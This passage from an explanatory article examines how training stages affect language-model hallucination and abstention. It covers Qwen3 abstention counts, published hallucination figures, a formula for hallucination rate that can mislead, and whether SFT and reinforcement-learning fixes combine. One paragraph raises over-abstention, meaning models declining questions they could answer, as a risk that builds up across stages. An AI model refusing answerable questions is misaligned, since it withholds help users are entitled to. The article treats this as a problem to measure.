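In the Qwen3 family too, the model trained only with ordinary SFT tried to write nearly every biography, while the one with later stages abstained on almost half. Qwen3 4B Instruct, which went through Alibaba's full post-training, declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies. The Qwen3 4B base model declined one after the researchers fine-tuned it on Tülu 3's large SFT dataset. Alibaba has not released its data or a copy of the model after SFT, so the comparison can't show at which stage Qwen3 4B Instruct learned to abstain.

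### What developers publish

For most commercial models, developers don't release versions from between training stages, and their figures compare finished models. In the GPT-4 report, for example, GPT-4 scores 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. The two models differ in both pre-training and post-training, and OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, data and training method. Such a comparison shows that the newer model is more accurate on the test, but not which change in training caused the improvement.

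The same is true of a more recent figure. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, which was apparently the rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This fall of about two-thirds could come from better knowledge, more frequent abstention or better use of search, and each would have different implications for training. Search alone can have a large effect, as it did on Llama 2 7B's biographies in the FLAME experiments.

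Figures that separate wrong answers from abstentions are more useful. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial web summary of Anthropic's system card (the developer's report of its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives such figures for ECLeKTic, a set of factual questions in several languages. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct if there were no other outcomes. The summary calls the model well calibrated on this basis, but that depends on how confident the model was in the answers it gave, about 27% of which were wrong. In a separate test with false-premise questions, it responded honestly 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

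Published rates are also hard to compare because "hallucination rate" has several definitions. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge, and had a hallucination rate of about 89%. Both can't be shares of all the questions. On this test, the hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers and gives the share of the remaining questions on which the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining:

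$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{abstained}}$$

GPT-5.4 therefore answered about 45% of all questions incorrectly and abstained on about 5%. The same formula would give Mythos Preview a rate of 18% on ECLeKTic. For the SimpleQA results given earlier, it would give 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

This definition measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but the rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 20 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it gives 50 correct answers and still only 40 wrong ones, but its rate rises to 40 out of 50, or 80%. Reporting the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions avoids this problem.

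### Whether repairs at different stages add up

A developer could use knowledge-aligned targets in SFT and then reward factual accuracy in reinforcement learning. The combined benefit depends on whether the two changes prevent the same false claims. Suppose the SFT change alone removes 40% of false claims and the reinforcement learning change alone removes 50%. If they work independently, together they remove 70%, because the second removes half of the remaining 60%. If the SFT change prevents only false claims that the reinforcement learning change would also prevent, together they remove 50%, and the SFT change adds nothing.

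*Stick to What You Know* compares the two approaches on OLMo 3 but doesn't combine them. Recall Rewrite, applied to the base model with only the Open Assistant data, had a supported share of 82.7% on WildHalu, against 78.5% for the developer's final model. On biographies, the final model did better, with 51.8% against 47.3%. The researchers take the overall result to suggest that better SFT data can match the gains from additional stages, and say it remains open whether combining the two would add their gains together. As far as the comparison shows, the final model wasn't trained specifically to avoid false claims, so its results are a poor guide to how a model with a repaired RL stage would perform.

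Teaching a model to abstain during SFT could make a later reward for abstention much more effective than it would be alone. As Goldberg noted, reinforcement learning can reward abstention only if the model sometimes abstains, and SFT can teach it to do so. If a model abstains on a question 10% of the time, about 57% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one abstention.

A later stage can also undo an earlier fix. A model that learned during SFT to decline questions about obscure people could lose the habit if developers then trained it with a right-or-wrong reward. Over-abstention might also accumulate across stages if each fix makes the model decline some questions it could have answered.

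Testing this would take four versions of one base model: one with ordinary training, one with only SFT changed to reduce hallucination, one with only reinforcement learning changed, and one with both changed. All four would need the same prompts and roughly the same amount of training. Methods such as FLAME already change both SFT and DPO, but an improvement from the whole method doesn't by itself show how much each change contributed. Researchers would also have to count each version's correct answers.
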